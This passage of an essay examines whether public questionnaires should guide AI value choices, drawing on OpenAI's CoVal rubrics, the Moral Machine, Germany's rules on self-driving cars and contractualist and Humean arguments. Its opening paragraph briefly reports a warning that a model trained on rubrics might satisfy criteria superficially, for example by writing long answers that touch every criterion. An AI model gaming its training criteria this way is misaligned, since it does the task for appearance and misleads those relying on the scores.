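These comparisons only measured existing models. To change a model, a developer could have it write several responses to each prompt, score them and train it to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. Hitzig and colleagues suggest using CoVal in controlled training experiments, but warn that a model might learn to satisfy criteria superficially, for example by writing long answers that touch on every criterion. They also stress that the rubrics represent participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that some criteria may conflict with higher-level principles such as safety. OpenAI can therefore overrule the public here too.

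*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people to compare models trained on feedback from different social groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal, white and female participants improved by 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points relative to their comparison models on the study's measures. The researchers also varied technical choices, such as the rating scale and the method for handling disagreement. A similar experiment with CoVal could train one model on the full rubrics and another on the core ones, then ask new participants which model they prefer. The participants should include people who had rated the winning criteria negatively, because they would be the most likely to notice what the core rubrics had left out.

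## What authority do stated preferences have over how AI should act?

OpenAI rejected its participants' preference for more targeted political content, and the researchers who surveyed people about kidney exchange used the answers only to break ties. Whether developers may overrule participants like this depends on how much authority the participants' answers have.

Self-driving cars make a good test because the public and a panel of experts reached opposite conclusions. Awad and colleagues reported that when Moral Machine respondents had to choose between a younger group and an older one in a crash, they spared the younger group about three quarters of the time. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had already concluded that in an unavoidable accident a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. German lawmakers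 followed the commission in a 2021 law, quoted in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022), which requires that a car not "factor in personal characteristics" when it can't avoid endangering someone's life.

Suppose a self-driving car will hit either a child or a pensioner. Do people's answers to the Moral Machine give Germany a reason to let the car spare the child? Here is the argument that they do.

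1. An AI system that affects people embodies value choices, whoever makes them.
2. The people affected have a claim to influence those choices.
3. Questionnaires show what those people want.
4. So the answers should guide the system.

Saying that people's answers should "guide" AI could mean that the answers determine how it should act, that they count as evidence, or only that they settle what law and rights leave open. Stronger versions of this claim need more support from their premises.

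### Testing the premises

The commission's rules tell engineers to prevent dilemmas with better sensors, better brakes and defensive driving. In the Technical University of Munich interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, discusses a car that suddenly meets a child on a cliff road. He thinks the only option is to brake as effectively as possible. That rule still involves a value choice, because a car that brakes in its lane still hits whoever is standing there, and a car that ignores age treats age as irrelevant. That does not mean the car needs a weight for every feature, since its designers can choose to leave some out.

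People also have a good claim to some say, because they bear risks from cars they did not choose. Futurium's *Researchers want to use this tool* quotes the Moral Machine team's call for a "global conversation" before cars make ethical decisions. But a claim to influence a rule is weaker than a claim to decide it. A rule that spares the young would put older people at greater risk, and the Moral Machine's users were mostly young. Even with a perfect sample, everyone else could outvote pensioners. Every vote has losers, which is a fair defence of a vote on a bus timetable but a weaker defence of a vote on whose life should count for less.

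Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that questionnaires show what people want, such as unstable answers. But even stable, honest answers can conflict. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes studies of nearly 2,000 people who thought a car ought to value occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put the occupants first. Both answers reflect something they want. Bigman and Gray's finding that most people choose equal treatment when given the option raises the same problem. Defenders of questionnaires can reply that a designer should ask for people's moral judgement of the policy. This works, but the designer then has to decide which kind of preference counts before anyone answers.

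### From what people approve to what is right

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. However many people take a survey, the fact that most of them spared the child does not establish that cars ought to do the same, and large majorities have approved of laws that almost everyone now condemns.

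The defender therefore has to supply an "ought". One candidate is that when people disagree but someone must choose a rule, everyone ought to accept the result of a fair procedure. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly argue that programmers can use society's combined opinion where ethicists have not agreed on the truth. On this view, the survey makes the rule legitimate without showing that sparing the child is right, just as a voter can accept an election result and still think the winner's policies are bad.

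I find no flaw in that principle, but it asks a lot more of a survey.

 

An election has a defined electorate, public debate beforehand, and courts that can strike down the result. The Moral Machine's visitors came from all over the world, and probably few of them thought they were helping to make German law. A survey would have a stronger claim to authority if a parliament commissioned it, drew a random sample and said in advance how it would use the results. Noothigattu and colleagues limit their voting system to cases that neither engineering nor the law can settle. German law settles the question of age, so their system would not put it to a vote.

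### Mistaken answers, and whether the mistakes cancel

Some respondents may favour a child over a pensioner because they are prejudiced against old people. Others may do so because they lack relevant facts. The Moral Machine told people exactly who would die, which no real car could predict with certainty. If a collision at a certain speed would kill a pensioner 60% of the time and a child 30% of the time, a respondent who wanted as few deaths as possible might steer towards the child.

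Preferences can also adapt to injustice, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have described. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for AI systems that learn from what people say they want. A pensioner who has heard for years that old people are a burden may agree that the car should hit her rather than the child. Her agreement would be poor evidence that the rule treats her fairly. But she may also agree out of generosity, because she has had a long life and the child has not. A designer can't tell which from her choice alone, and would disrespect her by dismissing a generous answer as "adapted".

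Defenders sometimes reply that individual mistakes cancel out in a large group. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows when this works. If 101 people answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person's chance is 40%. So adding people helps when their mistakes are scattered and does harm when most of them share the same prejudice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of people who label harmful content for an AI model. If most of them fail to notice a certain kind of discrimination, taking the majority label won't correct the mistake.

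Another reply is to follow informed or idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully. This works well for the collision-speed example, because a designer can give respondents the figures and ask again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it only a partial solution, since people's values also change for reasons other than being better informed. Someone who becomes a parent may start to care more about children in general, though neither their earlier view nor their later one is due to ignorance.

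In practice, nobody can survey idealised people, so someone has to decide what counts as a bias. The idealised public will agree with the commission if favouring the young counts as one, but may well agree with the Moral Machine's users if it doesn't. A designer who works out what people would say also gives up the main advantage of a fair procedure, which is that it relies on what people actually said.

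### Rights that a majority cannot override

The commission bases its case on human dignity and a 2006 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, not on public opinion. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so would treat them as mere instruments. When TUM's interviewer suggested that most drivers would probably spare the child, Lütge replied that a programmer is not in a driver's position, and that nobody may program a car along the lines of "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame".

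According to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily to blame, and a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. A program applies to everyone, and its authors write it in advance. Moral Machine users may have been reporting what they would do, or forgive, in the moment, rather than endorsing a general rule that cars will give less weight to pensioners' lives.

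The commission was more open to counting lives. It forbade offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable if it lowers every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed.

Age fails this test. Imagine ten unavoidable crashes a year, each threatening one child and one pensioner. If cars ignore age, about five children and five pensioners die. If cars spare the young, ten pensioners die. The total is the same, but the pensioners' risk has doubled. A defender of the public's view can reply that everyone who grows old was once young, so over a whole lifetime the rule moves risk from childhood to old age without singling anyone out. That is a serious argument for people born under the rule.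 Today's pensioners, however, would pay the cost without ever having had the benefit. (Counting lives may not pass the test perfectly either, since people who usually walk alone would gain less than people who walk in groups.)

Defenders can also ask who decides which rights people have. The commission concedes that the court's position is controversial in law and ethics, but says lawmakers should still follow it. Its rule therefore rests partly on the authority of the German constitution, and other countries would need their own argument for it. The commission's fourteen experts also failed to agree on whether a car may minimise deaths when several people are already in danger. But disagreement about the limits of a right does not show that a majority may ignore it. On age, the public may not disagree much with the commission's rule, if Bigman and Gray are right.

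### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more general objection, which would apply even if respondents made no mistakes and threatened nobody's rights. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a preference for one option over another contains neither. This matters when a system faces a case that the survey left out. Three people might all spare a child rather than a pensioner, but for different reasons, and so disagree about other choices.

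| Reason for sparing the child | Terminally ill child or healthy adult of 60? | Adult of 25 or adult of 80? |
|---|---|---|
| More years left to live | Spare the adult of 60 | Spare the adult of 25 |
| Has had less of life so far | Spare the child | Spare the adult of 25 |
| Less able to get out of the way | Spare the child | Spare the adult of 80 |

A single weight for age, fitted to answers about children and pensioners, cannot distinguish these three people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful information about values but should not be an AI system's target. They also separate the method of combining answers from the standard that makes an outcome right. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. A majority vote is a sensible way to find out what users would enjoy, but a poor way to decide whether the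 chatbot should be allowed to generate the stories, since the copyright holders might deserve a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected should negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, and that developers should be able to justify those standards to everyone on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. This is a version of contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A pensioner could object to a car that gives her life less weight because of her age, while a child's parents could object that an age-blind car ignores how much more the child has to lose. The pensioner's objection seems stronger, because the age-blind car gives the child the same protection as anyone else, but someone who believes in "fair innings" would disagree. Where people can't reach an actual agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept standards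 that people would hypothetically agree on. This raises the same problem as idealised preferences, because someone has to say what those people would agree to.

A defender of questionnaires can accept most of this objection and ask people for their reasons as well as their choices, as in the moral graph. The objection is therefore much more damaging to a survey that uses only pairwise comparisons.

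### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to a way of reasoning in which people revise both their judgements about cases and their principles until the two fit. They treat their judgements as evidence for a principle, but have reason to reconsider a judgement that conflicts with a well-supported principle.

The principle of sparing whoever has the most years left would explain the judgement that the car should spare the child. But women live longer than men on average, and rich people longer than poor people, so under the same principle the car would also favour women and the rich. Most people who reject that have to change the principle. They might try sparing whoever has lived less, which removes the problem with wealth but means the car would kill a person of 45 rather than one of 40. If that seems too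 small a difference to decide who dies, they can add a threshold. They then have to reconcile the result with another principle that many of them hold, that the law should protect everyone's life equally. Some will give up the rule about children, though they might still forgive a driver who followed it. Others will keep it as an exception to equal protection.

Both outcomes are coherent, which is the main weakness of the method. Careful people can reach different conclusions, and a prejudice can survive if it fits well with someone's other beliefs. Still, the method makes sensible use of survey answers, because anyone proposing a rule has to account for them or explain why they are mistaken. A designer could also take respondents through the steps by showing them what their answers imply and asking what they want to revise. Something like this happened in the kidney interviews by Keswani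 and colleagues, where explaining their choices led some participants to change them.

### Does it matter whether morality depends on us?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. To a realist, survey answers are like witness statements, which are useful if the witnesses were well placed and independent but of little use if they all made the same mistake. Realists can still disagree about the child. One who thinks people should save as many years of life as possible would tell Germany to change its law, while one who thinks dignity rules out ranking lives would tell it to keep the law, even if every respondent disagreed.

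Other philosophers think that morality depends on human attitudes. In the simplest version, an action is right if one's society approves of it, so a good survey would come close to settling which actions are right. The survey would still have to cover the right society. The preference for sparing the young varied between countries, so a self-driving car might need one rule in Japan and another in France. The survey would also have to measure the right kind of approval, since people answer differently when asked about a dilemma than when asked about a policy.

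More careful versions of this view appeal to the attitudes people would have after reflection. Hume based morality on human feeling, but on feeling corrected by taking a general point of view instead of a private one. On this view, a click on the Moral Machine is only a starting point. Researchers should then inform people, let them argue, and ask whether cars in general should spare the young.

So a realist and a follower of Hume could run much the same survey, but they would interpret any remaining disagreement differently. The realist thinks somebody is still wrong and further evidence or argument might show who. For the follower of Hume, morality depends on attitudes, so there may be nothing left to discover, which strengthens the case for settling the matter by a fair vote.

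### A rule learned from public answers

In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose dividing the work between experts and the public. They think committees get stuck on real conflicts of values because members hesitate to commit to one of several defensible answers. As an example, they cite the German commission's unclear statements about counting lives. In their scheme, experts choose the features, software turns these into dilemmas, the public responds to them, and a program learns a general rule from the responses.

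The program scores how far each option satisfies or violates each duty. In an invented example, a patient refuses medicine and a care robot must either accept the refusal or call the doctor. The rule might be to call if calling scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm, or if it scores at least 2 points higher on providing benefit and no more than 1 point lower on respecting the patient's autonomy. People can read such a rule and trace it to the cases behind it.

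Awad and colleagues tested the method on sixteen Moral Machine dilemmas, each a choice between sparing one person and sparing two. About 1,200 users had given about 15,500 answers, and the program learned from the majority's choice in each dilemma. In all sixteen, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally, even in the eight where this meant two deaths instead of one.

This rule might be unlawful in Germany. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the 2021 act does not say whether obeying traffic rules counts as a personal characteristic. They want the public sector, not car companies, to settle such questions.

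The method avoids the conflict over age by not asking respondents to choose between a child and an adult. Eight of the dilemmas involved only adults and eight only children. But the rule the program learned still determines that choice. It prefers an option only if, among other conditions, that option is no more than 1 point worse at sparing the young. In the researchers' scoring, sparing a child earns +1 on that duty and killing a child to spare an adult earns −1, a gap of 2. If the two are of the same sex and both are crossing legally, sparing the adult fails the condition and sparing the child meets it. The car would therefore spare the child, although no respondent had stated that preference.

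This condition was not needed to fit the answers, because a condition on legality alone would have reproduced all sixteen majority choices. The program found one of many rules that fit the data. Experts who want to keep age out of the decision therefore have to check the learned rule on new cases as well as choose the features.

Two other ways of limiting the public's authority are to let experts veto the result and to have people deliberate before they answer.

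| | Hybrid | Expert veto | Deliberation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people answer | Questions about features that experts have approved | Questions about any feature | Questions about any feature, after evidence and discussion |
| What happens to the question of age | Experts leave it out | People answer, and experts can refuse | Participants reconsider it before answering |
| Main weakness | The public may never learn what experts excluded | People may feel the survey was for show | It is slow, and organisers choose the evidence |

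Letting experts veto the public's answer about age is more open than leaving age out of the survey, because the experts have to reject a known answer and give reasons, as OpenAI did over political content. Johnston and colleagues add that policymakers can better handle a conflict between guidelines and public values if they know about it, and a survey that never mentions age would hide the conflict over age.

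Deliberation is the only one of the three that tests whether a preference survives new facts and opposing arguments. It would have to involve more than asking people to think carefully, which did not reduce framing effects among philosophers. It also would not guarantee agreement. The German commission spent ten months on its report, heard outside experts and took test drives, and still left some questions open.

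A country could combine these methods. A panel of citizens could hear the evidence and help choose the features, much as Awad and colleagues suggest for improving their own scheme. A larger random sample could then answer questions about both dilemmas and policies, and a court or parliament could reject any rule that violates rights. Some members of the public seem to want such limits. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight. Twenty people are too few to represent the public, but a larger survey could ask respondents how much weight their answers should have.
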